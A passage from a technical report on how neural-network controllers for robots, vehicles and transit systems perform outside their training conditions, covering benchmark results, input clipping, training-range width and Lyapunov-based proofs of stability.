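In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) had an exact description of the states they trained on. Their simulated car must follow a planned path past obstacles to a target. For each time step, they computed a set of states around the path from which some permitted action leads safely into the next step's set. They then trained a separate small network for each step on 100 states from its set, including 60 from near the boundary, using 70 for fitting and 30 for validation. They trained each network to steer the car towards the centre of the next set.

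To test the controller beyond these sets, the authors enlarged the first one by 10%, 20% and 30% and drew 1,000 random starts from each enlarged version. All 3,000 runs avoided the obstacles and reached the target. (The paper mentions an enlargement of 50% too, but reports no result for it.)

The enlarged sets contain the original one, so only some of the 1,000 starts lay outside it. The car has three state variables, so scaling the set by 1.3 multiplies its volume by $1.3^3\approx 2.2$, which puts about 545 starts outside the original set. For the smaller enlargements, the figures are about 421 and 249. No failures in 545 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%. The result is convincing for this narrow band, but it does not extend to starts further away.

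In one further run, the network reached the target from a point where an older controller, which solves an optimisation problem at each step, could find no action that led into the next set. The car presumably stayed outside the computed sets for at least two steps before it came back, so the network needed more than one good action to return to familiar states. The computed sets are deliberately cautious, so a start outside them may still be recoverable even though the older controller can't use it.

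### Changing the machine instead of the start

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the dynamics. Witty and colleagues would call this transfer, but the design is useful for any kind of test. The study uses six standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Each task has two or three adjustable parameters, for example the length of the pole or the friction of the joints, and comes in three versions:

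- *Default* fixes every parameter at its usual value.
- *Random* draws each parameter from an interval around that value.
- *Extreme* draws each parameter from two outer intervals, one below the random interval and one above it.

The authors trained controllers on each version and tested them on all three, with 15,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes per combination. They repeated this five times. The interpolation score is the success rate of a controller trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of the success rates in three training-to-test combinations: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. A controller that succeeds in 90% of episodes in two of these combinations and never in the third therefore scores zero.

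Averaged over the six tasks, PPO with an ordinary feedforward network succeeded in 78% of episodes on the default version and scored 71% for interpolation and 48% for extrapolation. A2C, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 78%, 77% and 64%. Results varied widely by task and algorithm. A2C on pole-balancing scored 100%, 100% and 94%, while PPO on the hopping robot scored 86%, 40% and 10%. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a controller trained on the default version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one. The average drop therefore depends on those ranges and isn't a general estimate of how fragile controllers are.

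The order was reversed on MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Success means reaching the top within 110 steps, and PPO scored 84% for interpolation and 90% for extrapolation. The authors suspected that the extreme version contained many easy cases, such as a light car with a strong engine. They mapped the reward over car mass and engine strength and found it was higher in the extreme regions. The largest of these regions had strong engines, and a controller that had learned to climb with a weak engine needed no new skill to climb with a strong one.

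The interpolation scores on MountainCar also suggest that some settings were impossible. Plain A2C, plain PPO and a version of PPO designed for robustness all scored between 84% and 85%. Such different methods most likely stopped at the same level because no controller can reach the top in time in the remaining settings. The study did not compute the best possible result for each setting, so it can't separate these cases from failures of learning. A parameter's distance from its training value is a poor measure of difficulty, and a test needs either a reference controller or a map of results like the study's.

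### Large pretrained robot policies

Results from small networks trained on one task might not apply to the large vision-language-action models that robot makers now use. These models take camera images and a written instruction as input and output robot motions. Many were trained on demonstrations from a wide range of robots and tasks, which should widen their training region.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The tests changed one aspect of the scene at a time. The change most similar to the other tests in this section shifted the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (about 6 to 29 degrees). It lowered the success rates of all ten models by 45 to 88 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97% to 37%, and π0, which had extensive pretraining,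 fell from 94% to 7%.

Moving the camera was about as damaging for many of the models. In that test, the arm and the objects can be where they were in training and only the picture differs, so a controller that acts on images can receive an unfamiliar input even when the physical state is familiar. New lighting and backgrounds did less harm to most models that also had a wrist camera.

Later studies report results on the same benchmark, though with different training procedures:

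| Policy | Reported by | Unchanged scene | New starting pose | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| π0.5 | *ΔWAM* | 96.9% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| X-VLA | *ΔWAM* | 98.1% | 89.7% | 23.4% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 96.2% | 60.9% |

*RoboSeed* (2026) ran its model once on each of the benchmark's 10,030 variants, with no training beyond the original LIBERO tasks. Overall success fell from 97% to 80%, and of the categories it singled out, the hardest was the 1,550 variants with a new starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) trains a policy to predict future video as well as actions, with extra weight on the parts that the robot's actions can change. The policy's success rate fell by only two points when the arm started in a new pose. Since one controller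 can succeed from nearly all of these poses, they must be recoverable, and the earlier models failed there because they had not learned to recover.

Pretraining on robot data does not explain which policies succeed. π0 was pretrained on robot data and failed, while the ΔWAM policy performed best without large-scale robot pretraining. Details of training or evaluation also make a large difference. *ΔWAM* lists a rerun of π0 that succeeded from 41% of the new poses, compared with about 6% in the original results.

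Success with one kind of change does not carry over to others. X-VLA handled new poses well but failed with most new camera views. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that ranked fourth of fourteen on the benchmark overall but succeeded in only 9.8% of the camera tests. Success also does not carry over reliably to other tasks. On a similar benchmark for two-armed robots, π0.5's success rate fell from 78% in the unchanged scene to 28% from new starting poses. The ΔWAM policy succeeded 81% of the time from new starting poses, but only 19% with a moved camera.

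Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and found that success rates were consistently lower than they would be if the changes acted independently. For example, two independent changes that each left 60% of the original success rate would together leave 36%. Tests that vary one thing at a time therefore overestimate how well a policy will do when several things differ at once.

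An everyday object can put the input outside the training region. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, added mirrors to simulated scenes and left the tasks and the trained policies unchanged. All five policies did worse with one mirror, with two mirrors and on a mirrored tabletop. The average loss ranged from 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points across policies. A mirror is also an obstacle, so they repeated the tests with non-reflective panels of the same shape. In 50% to 88% of the failures specific to mirrors, the robot had not touched the panel. The recorded motions were instead consistent with the policies reaching for reflections or misjudging where the real objects were.

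More varied training data helps with some of these changes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 trajectories from varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with new camera views, but only from 22% to 30% with new starting poses. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) suggests why both changes are difficult. Many policies express motions in a fixed coordinate frame, so the same action, such as moving toward a cup, requires different numbers from a different pose. The paper's policy uses a frame that depends on what the robot observes. It succeeded in 66% of the pose tests and 70% of the camera tests, the two categories in which the paper reports its largest gains. This resembles the scaled inputs for the double integrator, where a suitable choice of coordinates made unfamiliar states familiar.

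### Do stable dynamics explain the successes?

A mistake matters less in a system that does not amplify it. We can isolate this effect with the two controllers from the opening example by keeping their actions the same while changing the dynamics. Let $\dot x = ax + u$ with $|u|\le 2$, where $a=1$ is the original system.

| Dynamics | Holding controller recovers from | Releasing controller recovers from |
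|---|---|---|
| $a=1$ (deviations grow) | less than 2 from the target | less than 4/3 from the target |
| $a=0$ (deviations persist) | any distance | less than 2 from the target |
| $a=-1$ (deviations shrink) | any distance | any distance |

In the last row, the releasing controller still pushes the wrong way beyond 2, but the push can't exceed 2, and at those distances the system's own return is stronger. When actions are limited and the dynamics are stable enough, even a bad controller may appear to extrapolate well.

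The successful planner and the car both belong in the middle row because they stay where they are if the controller commands zero velocity. But stability doesn't separate the successes from the failures. The bicycle robot's deviations don't grow exponentially by themselves either, yet the cloned networks lost control of it. A robot arm normally holds its pose when it receives no command to move, yet most of the policies failed from new poses. An upright pendulum is unstable, but the network that Razin and colleagues trained brought it upright from all five distant starts. None of these studies varied stability while keeping the training method fixed, so the size of its effect in trained networks remains unmeasured.

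### Do the successful runs return to familiar states?

A controller that starts outside its training region only needs to get back into it, because from there it is doing what it learned to do. The tracking car is a close example. Xu, Serry and colleagues observed that its runs from different starts drew together around the planned path, and the networks for later steps had trained on states near that path. A flock that starts too spread out becomes more like the flocks its controller trained on as it gathers. Onken and colleagues similarly describe recovery from a small shock as switching to a path that begins at another starting point from training.

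This explains why a short stretch of reasonable actions can be enough, but not why those actions were reasonable. In the double-integrator study, some networks overshot and still came back, while the one with dead zones pushed the mass further away. Even a short return can fail, as with the robot arms, which would have to turn their joints by no more than about 30 degrees to reach a familiar pose. Fei and colleagues conclude that some models replay a memorised motion with little use of visual feedback. If the motion consists of relative movements, replaying it preserves the initial error. A joint that starts 0.1 radians off, half a metre from the gripper, leaves the gripper 5 centimetres from where it should be, which is enough to miss a cup handle.

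The time each run spends outside the training region would measure this effect directly. A run that stays outside for most of its length tests the controller's behaviour there much more thoroughly than one that returns after two steps. The tracking study has explicit sets for every step, so it could report this time exactly, but it reports only the final success rates.

### Were the tests easier than they looked?

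Easy settings account for the reversed scores on MountainCar and for part of the other successes. The flock's first "wider" range was slightly smaller by volume than the training range, because its velocities varied less. Nearly half the starts in the car's largest test set were inside the original set. But easy settings do not account for the flock's 88% success in the widest setting, or for the planner reaching its targets after a large shock.

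How the controllers were trained fits the split somewhat better. The bicycle study is the cleanest comparison because it changed only how the data were collected and kept the same network and expert. Training on examples from the learner's own mistakes turned failure into success. The flock controller also trained on such examples, the planner trained on its own runs from widely scattered starts, and most of the car's training states lay near the edges of its sets. The training of all these controllers therefore included recovery from states off the usual path. The cloned bicycle networks, like many of the robot policies, trained mainly on data from an expert that was already doing well. The ΔWAM policy is an exception, since it learned from demonstrations and still succeeded from 96% of the new starting poses.

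## Simulation comparisons of input limits, network design and training range

The controllers that coped with unfamiliar starts had different tasks, networks and training data from the ones that failed. Experiments that change one design choice and hold the rest fixed can separate the effects of these differences. An engineer can limit the network's inputs, change its structure, or train it under a wider range of conditions.

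### Scaling and clipping the inputs

A raw state mixes units, so a position in metres may be thousands of times larger than an angle in radians. Engineers therefore usually normalise each reading $x$ by subtracting its mean $m$ in training and dividing by its standard deviation $s$. Many then clip the result at some limit $c$:

$$\tilde x = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s},\,-c,\,c\right).$$

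With $m=0$, $s=2$ and $c=5$, readings of 10, 11 and 1,000 all become 5, so the network's output cannot change as the reading rises above 10. Clipping every input confines the network's inputs to a bounded box. This bounds its output too, even for a ReLU network whose output would otherwise continue to change linearly as the inputs grew.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 controllers on five simulated robots while varying over 50 design choices. Input normalisation was crucial on every robot except the one-legged hopper. They found little evidence that clipping inputs helps, though they suggest it where a simulator might produce extreme readings. But they tested the controllers under training conditions, where clipping seldom has much effect, so the result is only weak evidence about whether clipping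 helps with extrapolation.

Clipping a controller's input can greatly improve extrapolation. The releasing controller from the opening example eases off above $x=1$ and then pushes the wrong way. If its input is clipped at 1, the edge of its training region, it outputs $-2$ at every larger $x$, which makes it identical to the holding controller. Its region of attraction grows from $|x|<4/3$ to $|x|<2$, the largest possible.

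The same clipping does harm when the correct action keeps growing with the state. Suppose the system is still $\dot x = x+u$, but the actuator limit is raised to 30 and the controller is $u=-2x$ everywhere. Without clipping, the controller recovers from any $|x|<30$. With the normalisation above, its output cannot exceed 20 in magnitude, so it recovers only from $|x|<20$. From a start at 25, the state reaches 250 after 3.8 time units, while the network's input stays at 5. A monitor or fallback controller therefore has to read the unclipped values.

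The effect of clipping also depends on which input is clipped. Suppose a network for the mass on a rail applies the ideal switching rule to clipped inputs. If only position is clipped, at 10, the network treats every more distant mass as 10 away, and the rule allows a speed of at most 10. A mass released from 40 away accelerates to that speed, cruises, and brakes in the right place. If only speed is clipped, at 7.1, the highest speed that occurs when training starts at rest within 10 of the target, the network starts braking any faster mass 5 from the target. The mass released from 40 away is moving at 18.7 by then and needs 35 to stop.

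| Clipped input | Time to settle from 40 | Overshoots | Time to settle from 1,000 | Overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Position, at 10 | 6.0 | 0 | 102 | 0 |
| Speed, at 7.1 | 21.5 | 3 | about 2,670 | 99 |

Clipping the position amounts to a speed limit, which costs little time at moderate distances. Clipping the speed removes the one number the controller needs to decide when to brake. (These are illustrative calculations, and a trained network would apply the rule less exactly.)

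Engineers often clip all of a controller's inputs. *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Multi-Rotor Landing on Moving Platforms* (2023) divides the relative position, velocity and acceleration by assumed maximum values and clips each result to $[-1,1]$. The maxima are based on a hovering drone. Once the drone moves, readings can exceed them, and the controller then receives the maximum instead of the actual value.

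Normalisation can also fail when an input hardly varied in training. Its standard deviation $s$ is then near zero, and dividing by $s$ makes a small later change very large. With $s=0.001$, a change of 0.1 becomes 100. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes this problem in a simulated runner driven by muscles, where the large values saturated the network and the team went back to normalising by hand. Clipping the normalised inputs at 5 would have prevented such large values.

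Normalisation statistics that keep updating after training can hide a fault. If a fault holds a reading at 12, the running mean drifts towards 12 and the normalised reading drifts towards zero, which is what the network receives in normal operation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to freeze the preprocessing and check it on held-out scenarios. *NASDAQ* (2026), a training method that normalises and then clips, leaves episodes with abnormally low returns out of its running statistics. This keeps a few such episodes from stretching the scale, but the method then clips more of the data from them.

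### When the number of objects changes

A standard network has one set of first-layer weights for each input, so the number of inputs is fixed before training begins. The quadcopter controller in *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) takes 18 numbers: three each for position error, velocity and angular velocity, and nine for orientation. Because the position is measured from the goal, a network trained within a 2-metre box can fly to a goal anywhere in a large room. But the input has no place for another aircraft, because adding three numbers for its position would require weights that training never set.

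Designers can handle a varying number of objects in several ways, each with its own failure. They can reserve inputs for the largest expected number of objects and fill the unused ones with zeros. If the inputs are relative positions, zeros represent an object exactly where the robot is, so the network also needs a flag that marks empty places. Designers can instead feed in only the nearest few objects, but the network then has no information about the rest. They can also run one small network on each object and add up the results. This works with any number of objects, but with 14 neighbours instead of 6 the sum is about 2.3 times as large, which may itself be outside the training range. Averaging the results avoids this problem but loses the count, so the network may be unable to distinguish a crowd from a single neighbour.

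Roy and colleagues' flocking controller avoided the problem by running a copy of its network on each agent. It could therefore control a flock of 15 without retraining, though less easily than the flock of seven used in training.

A network also needs new inputs to use new kinds of information. In *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) controlled a small quadcopter's rotation rates with three inputs, the errors on its three axes. To train for a weakened motor they added one input for the loss of power, and to train for wind they added seven, for the wind and the aircraft's own velocity. Each version was a new network. In their comparison, the best network with three inputs kept the rotation rate close enough to its command to pass 98.0% of the time, while the best with seven passed 94.6% of the time. They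 attribute the difference mostly to the difficulty of sampling a larger space.

### Twelve bus lines at up to fifty times normal demand

Buses tend to bunch because a late bus finds more passengers waiting, spends longer at the stop and falls further behind, while the bus after it catches up. Holding a bus at a stop for a few seconds can restore the spacing. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to choose the holding time, between 0 and 60 seconds, on 12 simulated lines. Each decision uses 15 numbers that describe one bus and its surroundings, including its load, its delay and the time gaps to other buses. Higher demand therefore changes the values of the inputs but not their number.

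The networks were trained only at normal demand, for 500 episodes with each of 10 random seeds. The saved version of each network used for testing was also chosen by its score at normal demand. In the tests, the passenger arrival rate was multiplied by up to 50, either for a whole five-hour episode, suddenly after the first hour, or in schedules that rose and fell.

They compared four network designs:

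- an ordinary ReLU network;
- a network with tanh units;
- a spline network, which learns the shape of its curves as well as its weights;
- an arithmetic output layer, which adds and subtracts its inputs with weights pushed towards $-1$, 0 and 1, plus a quadratic correction.

All four used the same training recipe, which makes six changes to an earlier algorithm. It uses the lowest of several value estimates as the training target, rescales rewards, keeps some randomness in the actions, and drops a term that pulled actions towards recorded ones. It also delays and weakens a penalty for uncertainty, and uses only recent runs to detect changes in conditions. The baselines were a ReLU network without the six changes and an older version of the algorithm. The table lists median losses in thousands, so lower is better.

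| Controller | Normal | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 50× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no recipe | 861 | 862 | 939 | 1,134 | 1,267 | 1,416 |
| Older version | 791 | 799 | 878 | 1,025 | 1,196 | 1,428 |
| ReLU with recipe | 770 | 776 | 827 | **919** | **1,076** | 1,314 |
| Arithmetic with recipe | 772 | 778 | **807** | 950 | 1,098 | 1,293 |
| Tanh with recipe | 786 | 824 | 897 | 986 | 1,087 | **1,239** |
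| Spline with recipe | **756** | **762** | 820 | 971 | 1,121 | 1,335 |

No design was best in every test. When demand rose suddenly, the spline network was best at 5 times normal demand, ReLU at 10 and 20 times, and tanh at 50 times. ReLU was best on all three varying schedules. The recipe mattered more than the design. It cut the ReLU network's loss by 7.2% to 19.0%, depending on demand, whereas the arithmetic layer's advantage over ReLU at 5 times normal demand was 2.4%. The design mattered most at 50 times normal demand, where switching from ReLU to tanh cut the loss by a further 5.7%.

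However, the recipe mainly made the controller better both inside and outside the training range. It saved 91,000 at normal demand and hardly more at 5 and 50 times demand, where it saved 112,000 and 102,000. It clearly helped more outside the training range than inside it only at 10 and 20 times demand, where it saved 215,000 and 191,000. Relative to its own score at normal demand, the ReLU network with the recipe got 71% worse at 50 times demand, and the one without it got 64% worse.

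Medians also don't show the bad runs. At 20 times demand, only two of the ten arithmetic networks lost more than 1.2 million, compared with four of the ReLU networks with the recipe and seven without it. But one arithmetic network lost 1.85 million, the worst result of any design. Someone who has to deploy a single trained network might prefer tanh, whose worst seed lost 1.26 million.

The study has no optimal controller for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the extra loss at high demand was avoidable. It also gives no significance tests, and the original results for each seed no longer exist. The networks with the recipe also used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the six changes may not account for all of the improvement. No configuration isolates the effect of input clipping, and none was trained on varied demand, the obvious alternative.

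Smaller experiments in the same paper give different rankings. In one, the authors trained controllers for the simulated hopper without wind, using three seeds, and tested them with a steady push of up to 20 times the torso's weight. At 5 times the weight, the ReLU network with the recipe scored 255, down from 1,008 without wind, and the arithmetic network scored 62, down from 990. Another test started a point mass further from its target than in training. At five times the usual distance, an arithmetic network that also used a fitted model of the dynamics lost 10,000, against 138,000 for the older algorithm. But it did worse than the older algorithm at the usual distance, where it lost 2,916 against 168, and at fifty times that distance. The authors later found that the fitted model had ignored the controller's actions, so they treat this test as exploratory.

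### A bound that grows with distance squared

The same paper proves a bound on how far a controller $\pi$ can depart from a reference controller $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ outside its training region. Pick a training state, and let $d$ be the distance from it to the new state. At the training state, the two controllers' actions differ by at most $\delta$ and their slopes by at most $\varepsilon$. Along the line to the new state, the difference in slope grows by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At distance $r$ it is therefore at most $\varepsilon + Lr$, and adding this up from 0 to $d$ gives

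$$\|\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}\| \;\le\; \delta + \varepsilon d + \tfrac12 L d^2 .$$

The three terms are the value error, the slope error times the distance, and half the curvature times the distance squared.

As a made-up case, let $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $L=0.2$. In the bus study one unit of action is 30 seconds of holding.

| Distance $d$ | Value | Slope | Curvature | Bound | In holding time |
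|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 7.5 s |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 37.5 s |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 10 | 11.05 | 331.5 s |

Actions lie between $-1$ and 1, so two actions cannot differ by more than 2. The bound exceeds 2 beyond a distance of about 3.9, where it gives no information. The value error dominates the bound near the training state, but further out the bound depends almost entirely on $L$.

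The tested arithmetic controller has no known finite $L$. Its output layer, taken without the quadratic correction, is linear and adds no curvature. But the layers before it use a variant of ReLU whose slope jumps from 0.01 to 1 at zero, and no finite $L$ allows a jump. The same objection applies to the ReLU network. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang say so plainly and describe a revised version with tanh units in those layers, for which they can calculate $L$, but they report no driving results for it. (The ordinary tanh network is smooth as well, but they did not measure its constants.)

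A finite $L$ would not be enough to show that the controller acts well outside its training region. By default, the paper uses the tangent to the controller's output at the training state as its reference, so $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero. The bound then limits only how far the controller departs from that line, and the line itself might give bad actions. The demand multiplier is also not a distance between states, so fifty times the passengers does not mean $d=50$. Even a small error in each action can grow in closed loop.

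An ordinary Lipschitz constant gives a cruder bound that does cover ReLU networks. If the two controllers' outputs change by at most $K$ and $K_{\text{ref}}$ per unit of distance, the outputs differ by at most $\delta+(K+K_{\text{ref}})d$. This bound grows only linearly with distance, but it is usually looser close to the training state.

### Networks that return to a neutral output

A designer can choose how a network behaves far from its data instead of bounding that behaviour. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, needed this for robots that first copy demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. Their training rule penalises departures from the copied behaviour so that the robot doesn't forget what it learned. But in states that no demonstration reached, an ordinary network trained on the demonstrations may confidently prefer an arbitrary action, and the penalty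 then discourages the robot from choosing a different one.

Their network gives a spread of possible actions, and it is built so that far from the demonstrations this spread returns to its starting form, centred on zero and close to uniform over the permitted range. Its last layer receives a list of features $\varphi(s)$ and combines them with weights that have a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$. Before squashing, the action has

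$$\text{mean } \mu^\top\varphi(s), \qquad \text{variance } \varphi(s)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(s).$$

The features are periodic functions of fixed random combinations of the previous layer's outputs. The similarity of two inputs, $\varphi(s)^\top\varphi(s')$, depends only on the distance between them and fades as that distance grows. Training adjusts $\mu$ along the features of the demonstrated states. At a distant state the features are nearly perpendicular to all of those, so the mean is close to zero and the variance is close to its original value. The same algebra left Razin and colleagues' linear controllers at zero in unvisited directions, but here the design uses it deliberately.

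The property is exact only with infinitely many features. With 100 random frequencies, the similarity of two distant inputs is typically around 0.07 rather than zero. Distance is measured after the earlier layers, so if those layers (or a clipped input) give an unfamiliar state the same values as a familiar one, the network responds as confidently as it does in training.

Palenicek and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with 10 seeds each, mostly with 200 demonstrations per task. Replacing their network with a standard one made learning clearly worse in 6 of the 11 tasks. Only the full method succeeded at all on two of the hardest tasks, though on one of them it improved on the copied behaviour by only 10%. The tests measured how well a robot keeps learning in new states. The researchers did not freeze the finished networks and start them far from the demonstrations,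 so the effect on extrapolation, as this report uses the term, is untested.

A neutral output can also be unsafe. Sampling from an evenly spread distribution of actions helps a robot explore in simulation, but it makes a real machine move randomly. Using the mean instead gives an action near zero, which suits an arm that holds its pose when it receives no command. But in the system $\dot x = x+u$, zero action lets the state diverge. A controller that switched to zero outside $[-1,1]$ could not bring back any state beyond the edge, including those that the holding controller recovers.

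### What a wider training range costs

The most direct remedy is to train on more conditions. Robot engineers commonly do this with domain randomisation, which randomly sets masses, friction, motor strength and similar quantities for each training episode. Lee and *Physical AI* both warn that sampling from very wide ranges produces cautious controllers.

A small example shows the reason for this caution. Let the error $x_t$ follow $x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor and is usually 1. With the controller $u_t=-kx_t$, each step multiplies the error by $1-bk$. Suppose training draws $b$ uniformly from some range and chooses the $k$ that minimises the average squared error after one step.

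| Range of $b$ in training | Chosen $k$ | Error left after a step at $b=1$ | Stable up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0% | $b=2$ |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.92 | 8% | $b=2.2$ |
| 0.5 to 3 | 0.49 | 51% | $b=4.1$ |

Training on the widest range makes the controller stable with a motor four times as strong, but with the usual motor it now takes seven steps to remove 99% of the error instead of one. It is slower because $b$ is not among its inputs, so it has to use the same $k$ for every motor. A controller with memory could estimate $b$ from the result of its first step and avoid most of this compromise.

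Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared five widths of training range on 18 simulated tasks with three training algorithms. The narrowest randomised range varied masses by 15% either way, and the widest varied them from half to 1.8 times normal. They tested every controller on 15 machines close to normal and 15 further away. A narrow range often improved results on the machines close to normal, but widening it could remove the gains. The two widest ranges covered every test condition on the more distant machines, yet did not consistently beat the narrower ones there. In a task that involved spinning an object with a finger, controllers trained on a narrow range did well on machines outside it.

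They suggest that a wide range makes learning harder and leaves less experience in any one part of it. Training varied five quantities at once, each drawn evenly. Based on their published ranges, only about 2.7% of draws in the second-widest setting had all five quantities within the range used for the near-normal tests. In the widest setting, it was about 0.16%, or one draw in 600. *Physical AI* makes the general point that a range that includes the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

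In studies of single machines, a middle width of randomisation also worked best. For a simulated humanoid in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after narrow randomisation, 0.20 after a middle setting and 0.27 after a wide one. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) recommends varying a small quadcopter's mass, inertia and motors by 10% to 20%, because less variation reduced its accuracy in height and much more variation degraded control overall. The reward was not retuned for each width, and doing so might have reduced the loss of performance.

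Training with a fault does not guarantee better control under that fault. Bernini and colleagues weakened one motor of their quadcopter by up to 20%. Their best network trained without faults kept close to its commands 81.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the best one trained with faults. Under normal conditions, the two networks managed 99.5% and 95.4%. The second network had an extra input, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training with faults, and the researchers don't explain why that network did worse. They attribute the first network's robustness to very varied starting states, which had already exposed it to many of the situations that a weak motor causes.

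Gradually widening the training range can let a controller learn a range that is too hard to learn all at once. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a cart had to swing a pole upright while four physical quantities varied by up to 10%. A controller trained with the variation growing from zero over 500 episodes succeeded in simulation, while one trained with the full variation from the start failed to bring the pole up within seven seconds. *Physical AI* describes an automatic version of this method, which widens each range whenever the controller performs well enough in the current one.

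A controller reads its state, unlike its masses and motors, so it can respond one way close to the target and another way far from it. Training on a wider range of starting states therefore need not force a compromise. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner had to pass through four stages to earn the largest reward, and poor control at the first stage kept it from ever practising the later ones. Starting some of the training at all four stages improved the final result in all 20 paired runs with a very narrow network, and the gain lasted after ordinary training resumed. Control also improved at the first stage, the original starting range, with an average error of 0.22 instead of 0.61.

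That depends on the network being able to represent the right action at every distance, which the saturated tanh networks that steered the mass on a rail could not do. Training such a network on more distant starts moves the error closer to the target, unless the engineer also enlarges the network or changes its inputs.

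## Computer-checked proofs of where a controller works

A simulation test leaves gaps between its starting states, no matter how many it uses. A proof can cover every state in a region, including states that did not occur in training. For learned controllers, such proofs usually use a Lyapunov function, which lets an engineer show that a system reaches its target without solving its equations of motion.

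### Lyapunov functions and sublevel sets

Let the target be zero, and write the closed loop as $\dot x = f(x)$. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, define a Lyapunov function on a domain $D$ as a smooth function $V$ with

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0,\qquad \dot V(x)=\nabla V(x)^\top f(x)<0,$$

where the inequalities hold at every state in $D$ except zero. $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory, so $V$ behaves like an energy that the closed loop keeps losing. If time runs in steps, the last condition becomes that $V$ is smaller at the next state than at the current one.

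The states with $V(x)\le c$ form a sublevel set. If a sublevel set is closed and bounded and lies inside $D$, it is part of the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts in the set stays there, because leaving would require $V$ to rise above $c$, and $V$ keeps falling towards zero along it.

Take the releasing controller from the opening example, which eases off beyond $x=1$, and try $V=x^2$. Then

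$$\dot V = 2x\dot x=\begin{cases}-2x^2 & \text{for } |x|\le 1,\\ 6x^2-8|x| & \text{for } 1<|x|\le 3.\end{cases}$$

The check passes on $[-1.2,1.2]$, since $\dot V$ is negative everywhere except at zero and equals $-0.96$ at the ends. The sublevel set $x^2\le1.44$ fills this interval, so the whole interval is a certified region. The check fails on $[-1.5,1.5]$, where $x=1.4$ is a counterexample with $\dot V=+0.56$. The true region of attraction is $|x|<4/3$, so the certificate covers 90% of it.

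In one dimension, the checked interval and the sublevel set can coincide. With more dimensions they usually don't, and then $V$ can fall while the state leaves the checked domain. Consider a mass on a rail with feedback $u=-p-v$ and

$$V=1.5p^2+pv+v^2,\qquad \dot V=-(p^2+v^2).$$

A check on the box $|p|\le1$, $|v|\le1$ passes. But a mass at $p=1$ that is moving outward at $v=1$ leaves the box immediately, and the check gives no information about what happens outside. The largest sublevel set that fits in the box is $V\le5/6$, an ellipse with 59% of the box's area, and the certificate covers only the starts inside it. (This closed loop is linear and returns from every state, so the other 41% is safe too, but the check on the box does not prove it.)

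A failed check may mean only that $V$ is unsuitable. For the same mass and controller, $V=p^2+v^2$ gives $\dot V=-2v^2$, which is zero whenever the mass is momentarily at rest, so the check fails.

A system that moves in steps could jump over the edge of a sublevel set without landing on it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, deal with this by drawing a larger box that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the checked box. They then find the minimum $c^*$ of $V$ in the shell between the two boxes. If a state in the checked box has $V<c^*$, the next state also has $V<c^*$, so it cannot be in the shell and must still be in the checked box.

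Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, warn that requiring $V$ to fall throughout the box often makes a check fail even though a valid certificate exists. They instead check that, at each state in the box, either $V(x)$ exceeds the chosen level or $V$ is falling. On $[-1.5,1.5]$, where the releasing controller failed, the condition "$x^2>1.44$ or $\dot V<0$" holds everywhere, and the certified region is again $[-1.2,1.2]$.

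### Training a controller together with its proof

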